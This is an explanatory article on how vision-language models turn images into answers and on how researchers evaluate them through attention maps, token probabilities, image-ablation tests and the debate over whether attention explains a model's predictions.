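# Inspecting attention weights and token probabilities to evaluate multimodal models beyond their generated answers

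## How a vision-language model produces an answer, and what can be measured on the way

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Most combine a language model, like those behind text chatbots, with an image encoder, a separate network that turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and charts, and answer questions about pictures. Developers mostly evaluate them by asking questions with known answers and counting how many the model gets right.

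That count can mislead in two ways. A model asked about the colour of a banana can answer "yellow" without using the image. It can also answer wrongly even though the relevant detail reached its internal states. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives both problems as reasons to look beyond accuracy. Researchers therefore measure quantities inside the model, chiefly attention weights and token probabilities. An attention weight is the share of the information gathered at one position in the model that comes from another position. A token probability is the chance that a particular word or word piece comes next. Researchers disagree about how strongly these numbers show that a model has understood an image. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing where in the computation each number arises.

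### From pixels to a written word

A user might give a model a photograph of a street crossing and ask, "What colour is the traffic light?" LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that many studies still use, is a good example because its parts are simple. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the model, which connects an image encoder, CLIP, to a language model through a small two-layer network.

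The encoder takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24. It turns each patch into a vector, and its layers mix information among the patches, so the vector for the lamp also carries some information about the pole and the sky around it. The two-layer network then projects each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. These projected vectors are the visual tokens, and *Script* (2025) reports 576 of them per image. The language model receives the visual tokens and then the question's tokens as one sequence.

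From there on, the language model processes image and text positions in the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it has 32 decoder layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each layer updates the vector at every position (the hidden state) by adding information from earlier positions and then transforming the result. After the last layer, the output layer uses the hidden state at the final position to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are converted to probabilities, and the decoding procedure picks a token, such as "green". The model then runs again with that token added, and repeats this until it produces an end marker.

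Newer models are more complicated than this. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that accepts images of varying size and a projection that compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers, so the image enters the language model more than once. It adapts this idea from an earlier model, DeepStack.

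Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which visual entry point decides the answer. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, fed the edited version to either the first entry point or the later ones, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers changed when only the later entry points received the edit, and 5% when only the first did. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, editing the first changed 65 to 74% of the answers and editing the later ones changed none. A study that alters visual tokens only at the input would therefore miss most of what determines the colour answer in DeepStack. Qwen's later entry points can still affect the answer, however. When they received a conflicting stripe pattern, the 32-billion-parameter model switched 20% of its answers if the image at the first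 entry point was sharp and 81% if it was mildly blurred. The same blur caused no errors without the conflicting pattern, so accuracy did not reveal the shift towards the later entry points.

A few models have no encoder and pass patches almost directly to the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares the two designs at equal training compute and reports an average of 44.4% on visual questions with an encoder and 39.0% without one.

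### Attention weights and token probabilities

Each decoder layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. At every position a head computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The attention weight with which position *i* reads from position *j* is a softmax of query-key products:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

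Here *d* is the number of entries in the query vector, and the sum stops at *i* because a position cannot attend to later ones. For example, a query (1, 1, 1, 1) at the end of the question might have only three visual tokens to attend to: the lamp with key (1, 1, 1, 1), the pole with key (1, 1, 0, 0) and the sky with key (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products of the query with these keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the exponentials of these are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.665 for the lamp, 0.245 for the pole and 0.090 for the sky.

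The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

With values (3, 0) for the lamp, (0, 2) for the pole and (1, 1) for the sky, the output is 0.665·(3, 0) + 0.245·(0, 2) + 0.090·(1, 1), or about (2.09, 0.58). A token's contribution depends as much on the size of its value vector as on its weight. If the lamp's value had been (0.1, 0), it would have added only 0.07 to the first number despite having the largest weight. The extreme case is attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the question but contribute little to the output.

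Token probabilities come from a second softmax, this time over the logits *z* of the whole vocabulary:

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

If "green" has a logit of 5, "red" 3 and "yellow" 2, and every other token scores too low to matter, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model outputs "green". It would also output "green" if the probabilities were 0.40 for "green" and 0.39 for "red", so the written answer doesn't show how far apart the two were. Du and colleagues measure this as the margin between two candidate answers, log *p*(green) − log *p*(red), which here is 5 − 3 = 2 because the denominator cancels. For answers of several tokens, they add up the log-probabilities.

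Researchers can also analyze hidden states by converting them into token scores at intermediate layers (the logit lens) or by training small classifiers on them (probes).

### What papers call cross-attention

Strictly speaking, cross-attention is a separate kind of layer in which text positions read only from the image. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision has such layers, and *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) uses them to map which regions the model weights when it names an emotion. LLaVA and the Qwen family have none. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors "are simply put in the context of the language model". Many papers also use "cross-attention" for attention from words to image patches in models without these layers, where they measure ordinary self-attention and then keep only the weights from text positions to visual tokens.

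In a true cross-attention layer, the weights on the image always add up to 1, even if the layer contributes almost nothing to the answer. In self-attention, the weights are spread over both the visual tokens and the words of the prompt, so the image's total share can vary, and many studies use that share as their signal. When the image comes before the question, the visual tokens cannot attend to the question, and only later positions can select the visual information relevant to it.

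Some models also limit how far back a layer can attend. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model in which most layers attend to a window of 128 tokens and the rest attend to the whole context. When the image is more than 128 tokens back, only the full-context layers can attend to it directly, so an average over all layers will understate the share of attention it receives in those layers.

### How a heatmap comes about

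LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every text position has 1,024 sets of weights, each with 576 weights on the image. A heatmap shows one set, or an average of several, as a 24-by-24 grid stretched over the photograph. Whoever draws it has to choose the layer, the head and the text position, such as the word "light" in the question or the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces the first word of its answer.

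Published methods differ in how they combine attention weights across tokens, heads and layers. *Anatomy of a Feeling* averages over text tokens and heads but keeps the layers separate. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages over heads and then over layers, and reports the share of attention that goes to the image, the prompt and the text generated so far. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the heads separate, sums each head's weights on the visual tokens and averages that total over text positions.

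Averaging attention across heads can hide a single head that attends strongly to the relevant object. If one head in a layer places 0.60 of its attention on the lamp and the other 31 place 0.02 each, the layer average is 0.038. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows how unevenly attention to an object can be distributed across heads, using maps for questions that ask the model to locate an object. The average over all heads concentrated on the right object, and so did the average over 20 selected heads. Without those 20, the concentration largely disappeared.

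Plotting software usually scales the colours of an attention map from the lowest to the highest weight on the image, so the map can look equally bright whether the image receives 3% or 60% of the total attention. A bright cell marks a token's position, but the encoder has already mixed that token's content with that of its surroundings.

### Comparing a signal with the answers

The simplest check on an internal signal is whether it correlates with correctness. A researcher computes one number per question, such as the share of attention on the image, and compares its values for right and wrong answers. The correlation may not have the expected sign. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 yes/no questions and found that attention on the image was 0.46 standard deviations higher when the answer was wrong. Such a comparison cannot show whether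 attention affects correctness, since a cluttered picture might both draw attention and cause mistakes.

Many studies summarise the comparison as an AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two correct answers have signals of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *RECAP* (2026) trained probes on the outputs of ten selected heads to predict whether the next 20 tokens would be correct. The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.67, which means they ranked about one pair in three in the wrong order.

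A heatmap that peaks on the traffic light is plausible because a person would look there, but it is faithful only if reading from those tokens caused the model to write "green". A model that inferred the colour from the moving cars could produce the same map. Correlations are not enough to tell these cases apart. The test is to change something, for example by hiding the lamp (occlusion) or recolouring it, and check whether the answer or its probability changes accordingly.

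### POPE, a test with one-word answers

Internal signals are easiest to study when the answer is a single word, which is one reason studies in this area so often use the benchmark POPE. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* to measure how often models report objects that are not in the picture. Each question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is yes for half the questions. The benchmark has three splits of 3,000 questions each, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random split chooses them at random, the popular split chooses those most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial split chooses those that most often appear together with the objects in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. An extended version uses three image collections and, according to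 *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), has 27,000 questions.

The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) and recall (how many of the objects present get a "yes"). F1 overrates models that answer "yes" too often, since a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 with only 50% accuracy. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that the first LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions in the random split and reached 54% accuracy.

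Even for yes-or-no questions, it is easy to read the probabilities of the wrong tokens. The vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5 has separate entries for "yes" and "Yes", each with and without a preceding space. Jayakumar and Thilak report that over 9,000 questions the model produced only the capitalised forms with a space. A script that compares the logits of plain "yes" and "no" therefore uses two tokens that the model never wrote. On the adversarial split, this turned 924 of 1,644 "No" answers into "yes" and lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, a larger change than the improvement that five of six published methods report for that split. The six papers don't describe how the answers were read, so readers can't tell whether the error affected any of the results. Looking up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary gave sensible scores on all five models in the audit. Searching the written text was less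 dependable, because for InstructBLIP the search picked up the wrong word and scored every answer as "yes".

### Who can measure what

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can record every attention weight, hidden state and logit. Companies that offer models only through an interface do not expose these values, and at most return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the larger vendors provide.

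| What a researcher can obtain | Models |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, hidden states, all token probabilities | Open-weight models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL |
| Probabilities of up to 20 tokens per position | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Probabilities of up to 5 tokens, in some configurations | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Text only | o1, GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro, all Claude models |

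Access to token probabilities has narrowed. Google announced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, in a post by Dong (2025), *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, but the next main version, released four months later, did not offer them. OpenAI does not return them when a model writes out its reasoning; a thread on the company's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists the request for log-probabilities as ignored and the matching response field as always empty.

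If an interface returns only the five most probable tokens and "red" is not among them, a researcher knows only that its probability is no higher than the fifth token's. If the interface returns only text, the researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions this fallback and its cost. A hundred calls would estimate a probability of 0.84 to within about seven percentage points. Sampling cannot recover attention weights, so outside researchers who study attention work on open models, often ones much less capable than the best commercial models.

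Even when weights are open, inspecting different models takes practical work because layer names and arrangements differ between them. An earlier tool, *LVLM-Interpret* (2024), displays raw attention and related maps interactively, but according to Sheta and colleagues, the vision-language tools of that generation each supported only one model. Their toolkit, VLM-Lens, supports 16 base models and more than 30 variants through one interface. The user writes a short configuration file specifying the model, images, prompt and layers to record. The toolkit then attaches a function called a hook to each of these layers, which copies the layer's output into a database whenever the layer finishes running.

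The 16 models include LLaVA, BLIP-2, InternVL, Qwen2-VL, Molmo, Pixtral and PaliGemma, as well as CLIP, which matches images with captions but doesn't generate text. For one demonstration, the team made pictures of colour words, each printed in a colour other than the one it names, on a background of a third colour. They asked for "the color in this image" and compared the hidden states at each layer with those for ordinary pictures of each colour. Adding another model requires one new class and no changes to the rest of the code.

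## What tests that only read the answers can and cannot show

Researchers can learn a good deal about how a model uses images by removing or altering the picture, asking the same question again and comparing the answers. They don't need to record anything inside the model, so this works on any model, including commercial ones that return only text. Such tests have produced much of the evidence that benchmark scores overstate visual understanding.

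### Asking without the image

The simplest test is to withhold the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored the commercial models and, on average, the radiologists.

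The 70 to 80% figure includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 80% with the images and guesses at random without them still keeps 50/80 of its accuracy, or about 63%. The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was left out without comment. Benchmark designers often use the "best guess" prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some.

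How well models can answer without the image varies widely by benchmark. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, withheld the images from 18 benchmarks and had five models answer each question eight times. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions. They discarded 40.7% of the 23,250 questions because they were too easy to answer from the text. But *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models' scores fall by 34 to 61 percentage points without the image.

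A blind test shows that a model could answer without the image, but not that it ignored the image when it had one. Someone who knows that bananas are yellow may still look at the banana. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison of answers with and without the image as a stand-in for whether the model used the image, which the output alone cannot reveal.

### Damaging the image

POPE, a yes/no benchmark on whether an object is in the picture, holds up well in a blind test because most models score 50% without images, the same as guessing. But *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found that models need surprisingly little of the image to do well on it. Deleting a random 75% of the visual tokens before they reached the language model lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by only about 3%. Two larger models scored slightly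 higher with a quarter of the tokens removed than with all of them.

The encoder mixes information among patches, so the remaining tokens may carry much of what the deleted ones held. Lan and colleagues therefore also damaged the photographs themselves. With intact images, the seven open models they tested scored 94 to 98% on POPE and answered "yes" to 93 to 99% of the questions about objects that were present.

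| Change to the photograph | Result on POPE, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| No image | 50–57% accuracy |
| 75% of the area blacked out | 76–81% accuracy |
| Image mixed with random noise, at 75% strength | 54–75% accuracy |
| The object's own pixels blacked out | 67–94% "yes" |
| A box around the object blacked out | 44–84% "yes" |
| The object replaced by an unrelated one (six models) | 27–63% "yes" |

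Lan and colleagues conclude that the models' reliance on vision is shallow and that the surrounding scene is often enough to sustain a "yes". The replacement test supports this best, because it removes the object and makes "no" the right answer, unless the photograph contains a second object of the same kind. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time. The other rows are weaker evidence. A blacked-out area in the shape of a dog still shows that there is a dog, which may be why "yes" answers fell further when a box hid the outline too. The accuracy figures also look more stable than they are, since guessing gives 50%. When LLaVA-1.5-7B falls from 94% to 76%, it loses 18 of its 44 points above guessing.

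The yes/no format could be forcing models to commit to an answer, so the team added "unknown" as a third option. This changed little for most models. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B never answered "unknown", even without an image. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 81% of the heavily noised images, but for 5% of those with three quarters blacked out and never without an image.

Lan and colleagues also reworded 117 of the questions to ask openly which objects were in the picture, and checked where the model ranked the object's name among all possible next tokens. The median rank was 85 with the original image and 458 after the object had been swapped. They take the low starting rank as a sign that the models encode the object only weakly. It may be weaker evidence than that, because an open answer can begin with "The" or with any other object in the scene. The drop after the swap shows that the object's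 presence affected the probabilities. On the yes/no questions, hiding the object often weakened the preference for "yes" without changing the answer, an effect that a test based only on answers would miss.

### Editing the detail that decides the answer

Blacking out part of a photograph can make the right answer unclear. In *VFaith*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) avoided this by editing images so that a different answer became correct. They took reasoning questions from two existing benchmarks and used AI models to find the visual cue behind each answer and suggest a change that would make another option correct. An image generator made the change, and people checked the result. One edit replaced the statue of Christ the Redeemer above Rio de Janeiro with the Statue of Liberty and left the city unchanged.

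A model that reads the image should do about equally well on the original and edited versions. On the edited images, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 89.0% to 82.8%, GPT-4o from 81.5% to 75.6%, and the open model InternVL3-78B from 78.3% to 60.4%. A small reasoning model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, hardly changed, from 67.3% to 66.6%. Most answers to the edited images were still right, so the models cannot simply have memorised the benchmarks.

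Yu and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. Across models, 69 to 88% of these wrong answers repeated the original answer. Random errors on four-option questions would do so about a third of the time. The team suspects that the models had memorised the questions or were relying on patterns learned in training. But a model that failed to detect the edit would also repeat its old answer. On 91 extra questions about what the edited detail looked like, the best model scored only 50.5%, so poor perception is probably part of the explanation. It isn't the whole explanation, because InternVL3-78B had one of the best scores on these questions and the largest drop on the main ones.

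Edits can also unintentionally change a question's difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 14 points higher on the edited versions of the 57 creativity questions than on the originals.

### When the picture contradicts what the model knows

Yu and colleagues avoided edits that defied common sense, whereas Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made such edits deliberately in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They gave animals an extra leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and altered flags and chessboards. Five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17% on the altered pictures overall and 2% on the altered animals. About 76% of all answers would have been right for the familiar version. People working under a time limit scored between roughly 45% and 96%.

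Telling the models to rely only on the image helped very little. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that recognising a familiar subject helps trigger the familiar answer. More recent models have similar trouble. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports on ten models that could identify objects in the original pictures. When an essential part was edited out, none detected its absence more than 75% of the time, and four detected it less than half the time.

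Models can also follow the image when they shouldn't. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge and asked each question twice, first telling the model to consider only the image and then telling it to ignore the image. One model, shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the picture, still answered that the rind is usually red. A pair counts as correct only if the model assigns the right answer a higher probability both times. Six small open models got an average of 14.7% of pairs right.

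The team then replaced each picture with a sentence stating the same odd fact. When told to use the evidence, the models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture 45.7%. When told to ignore it, they succeeded about 69% of the time with either format. The weakness is therefore mainly in following pictures. The team acknowledges that part of the gap is expected, because the sentence states the answer outright and the picture has to be interpreted.

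### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

*Seeing or Knowing?* separates two explanations for a wrong answer. Either the visual evidence was lost before the model formed its answer, or the evidence was still available and the model did not use it. A correct answer can also come from either the image or prior knowledge.

| | One possible cause | Another possible cause | Can an altered image tell them apart? |
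|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | The model read it from the image | The model supplied it from prior knowledge | Usually: change the deciding detail and see whether the answer follows |
| **Wrong answer** | The model never encoded the deciding detail | The model encoded the detail but did not use it | Not by itself: both causes can produce the same wrong answer |

Suppose a model is given a picture of an ordinary chicken and answers that it has two legs. It may have counted them, or it may have relied on what it learned about chickens in training. If a researcher adds a third leg to the picture and the model answers "three", it is probably counting. If it still answers "two", it was probably relying on its training. But the researcher can't tell from the answer alone whether the vision encoder failed to capture the third leg or the language model received that information and answered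 "two" anyway.

The strongest reason to look inside a model is to learn how to fix it. A lost detail calls for a better encoder or a higher resolution, but neither would help much if the detail is already there and the model doesn't use it. For example, when Li and colleagues took pictures of animals with altered numbers of legs and reconstructed them from three models' final-layer visual tokens, people could usually still count the legs that the models had miscounted.

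Some answers are marked wrong because of faults in the test rather than the model. Yuan and colleagues audited 23,250 questions and found 695 that all 12 models they tried got wrong. Manual checks found that 27.8% of those 695 were defective, with wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring. Editing the image or taking internal measurements is of little use until someone has checked the question.

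### How far behavioural tests can go

There is a good case for testing only behaviour, because users see only the answers. A hospital can test whether a model's report changes when the scan changes, even on a closed model and without any theory of attention heads. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents. It proposes that researchers systematically vary an agent's surroundings and observe what it does, as scientists do with animals, to complement the study of internals. In one of its examples, a very simple controller for simulated walking robots can match trained ones on the usual benchmarks. Researchers can find the difference without inspecting either kind of controller, by making the sensors noisy. The trained controllers then get much worse, while the simple one keeps working because it doesn't use the sensors.

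Behavioural tests can also help with the bottom row of the table. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models up to 32 solved examples before the real question, such as other animals with their visible legs correctly counted. These examples shouldn't help much if a model cannot count legs, but they should if it can and normally falls back on what it knows about the animal. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points on altered images and only 2.9 on ordinary ones, so many of its original errors were probably not failures to see.

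The counting results are a little less clear. The two largest models gained about 30 points on altered animals but lost 6 to 7 on ordinary ones, so the examples may also have made them more likely to give unusual numbers.

A negative result would be much harder to interpret. Vo and colleagues also tried solved examples of altered pictures, but they did not help. The models may have been unable to count the extra parts, or the examples may not have changed how the models approached the task. The smaller models that Wang and colleagues tested gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered images. Even a success shows what a model can do after seeing examples, which is only indirect evidence of what went wrong when it answered without them.

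### What an internal measurement must add

An internal measurement is taken from the computation that produced the answer, but it can be just as ambiguous as the answer. Lee, Liu and colleagues' *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model with a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word for a doctor. If every doctor in the data is male, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and only examples that separate the two can show which. Lee and colleagues favour using internals for evaluation, but only where the claims are falsifiable, hold up on new data and predict behaviour. They cite earlier criticism that attention heatmaps often build intuition without yielding a claim that an experiment could refute.

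Internal measurements also take more work than checking answers, and those that need attention weights or hidden states work only on open models. Asking a question again without the image takes one extra call and works on almost any model. If a high share of attention on the image predicts correct answers no better than this check, there is little reason to measure it.

An internal signal could be worth inspecting if it distinguished evidence the encoder lost from evidence the model had but didn't use, or if it identified unreliable answers about a user's own photograph, which has no edited version or answer key to check against. Suppose the model answers "two" for the three-legged chicken, and its attention map is bright over the third leg. The map alone doesn't show that the model registered the leg and failed to use it, because a head can attend strongly to a patch whose visual token contains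 nothing about a leg. To support that conclusion, a researcher would have to show that the map looks different when the encoder has lost the leg, and that changing what the model reads from that patch changes its answer.

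## Arguments about what an attention weight means

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the bright patches of an attention map show the reasons for a model's answer. The early debate was about small text classifiers that are now obsolete, but several of the arguments apply equally to heatmaps over photographs.

### The 2019 debate

Most of the early experiments used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces an updated summary vector at each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Each text therefore had one set of attention weights, applied just before the final layer.

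Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One such measure is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word. They ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.37 on movie reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both.

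They also expected different weights to give different predictions. To check this, they froze a trained network and replaced only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights often hardly changed the output. For many texts, they also found very different weights that kept the output within 0.01 of the original. In one scathing movie review, the model's own weights singled out the word "waste" and the substitute weights the word "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 both times. However, changing the weights did change the predictions for hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in those notes clearly indicate the diagnosis.

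Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set individual attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers and rescaled the rest. Removing the most attended item usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. They then removed items one after another, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the class changed. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradients or better.

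Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had found their substitute weights through a separate search for each text, and that no trained model had produced them. They also pointed out that a two-way classifier reduces a review of about 179 words to one number, so there are bound to be many sets of weights that give the same number. They proposed four tests of their own.

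| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the model with equal weights on all words | F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.88 on movie reviews and from 0.78 to 0.71 on the diabetes notes |
| Retrain from different random starting points | Attention stayed similar on single sentences from film reviews but varied widely on notes without diabetes |
| Give the learned weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation | F1 of 0.905 on movie reviews, against 0.863 with equal weights |
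| Train a second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention | It matched them closely, but its weights gave the simpler network an F1 of only 0.700 on movie reviews |

The second model shows that a model can make the same predictions with quite different attention. But the second model's weights were much less useful to the simpler network, so the original weights contained information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the dispute depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. People judge plausibility, and Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran human studies on tasks where attention agreed with other importance measures. They concluded that even on these tasks, attention maps were unsuitable for increasing trust in a model.

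### What still applies

The correlations don't carry over to vision-language models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing one of the 1,024 sets of attention weights at a text position may have no effect because the other sets are unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because the weights in a heatmap are the ones the model computed and used, even if other weights would have produced the same output.

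Their point about two-way classifiers also applies to POPE, since very different attention patterns could lead to the same "yes". If a researcher alters the attention and the answer stays the same, this is weak evidence that the attention didn't matter.

Serrano and Smith's result about encoders probably matters most today, because current models mix information between tokens in dozens of layers. Their method of changing attention weights and observing the effect has also lasted. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field moved from drawing attention patterns to intervening on them.

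### Equal outputs and tiny contributions

Different weights in a single attention head can give the same output. Suppose a head reads from two patches of the same green lamp, both with the value vector (2, 1). Weights of 0.7 and 0.1 add 0.7·(2, 1) + 0.1·(2, 1) = (1.6, 0.8) to the head's output. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 add the same amount, as does any other split of the 0.8 total. The bright spot on the heatmap could therefore move from one patch to the other without changing anything later in the model.

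This can happen even when the value vectors differ. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that infinitely many sets of weights generally give a head the same output when there are at least two more tokens than entries in each value vector. LLaVA-1.5-7B's value vectors have 128 entries, so each head's weights on the 576 visual tokens could vary in at least 447 independent ways without changing its output.

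Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no influence. They call the remainder effective attention, but it can contain negative numbers, so it no longer consists of shares. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) restricts the proof by counting an alternative set of weights only if the head could compute it from its queries and keys, which may rule out many alternatives.

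A patch that looks dim on an attention heatmap can contribute more than a bright one, because a token's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.009. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.1, about eleven times as long, although its patch would look one-ninth as bright.

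Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, compared attention weights with vector lengths in BERT, an early text model. The marker that separates two passages received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, and vector lengths typically stayed within about 22% of a head's average. Raw weights are therefore most misleading for special tokens and attention sinks, at least in that model. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found the reverse problem in GPT-2, where some tokens that received little attention had much longer value vectors.

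Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales accounts for differences in length, but the vector's direction matters too. A long vector that raises the logits of "green" and "red" equally does not affect the choice between them.

### From one head to the answer

When a head in a middle layer attends to the lamp's position, the vector there already combines information from many places. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing to find the visual tokens that matter. This method corrupts the input, then restores individual internal values to see which ones bring the answer back. The tokens with a large effect often lay outside the region the question was about. A heatmap can therefore peak on a patch of road because that patch's token carries information about the lamp. A researcher who expected the peak to be on the lamp would wrongly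 conclude that the model had overlooked the lamp.

Similar attention weights can also precede different answers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a text model instructed not to use a certain word. The model's average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed, so these averages did not distinguish failure from success.

Later layers can undo what a head contributes. If a head raises the logit of "green" by 1.5 and a later layer responds by lowering it by 1.4, the net effect is only 0.1, but the head's attention map looks the same as if the full 1.5 had reached the output. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, describe how later layers can also use the pattern of weights itself as information, on top of the content it selects.

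### Rollout and gradient-weighted relevancy

Several methods try to repair attention maps by combining the weights of all layers. The simplest is attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It works in four steps:

1. Average the weights over all heads in each layer.
2. Mix each layer's average equally with an identity matrix, because every position also keeps its own earlier content.
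3. Multiply the resulting matrices from the first layer to the last.
4. Read off the row for the position that produces the answer.

A model with two layers and three tokens (the lamp, the pole and the end of the question) can show the effect. In the first layer, the pole's token puts 0.8 of its attention on the lamp and 0.2 on itself, and the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the end of the question puts 0.1 on the lamp, 0.8 on the pole and 0.1 on itself. A raw attention map of the second layer would make the pole look eight times as important as the lamp.

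After step 2, the pole's row in the first layer is 0.4 for the lamp and 0.6 for itself. The question's row in the second layer is 0.05 for the lamp, 0.4 for the pole and 0.55 for itself. The lamp's total is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.21, and the pole's is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Rollout thus traces much of the information that the question took from the pole's position back to the lamp.

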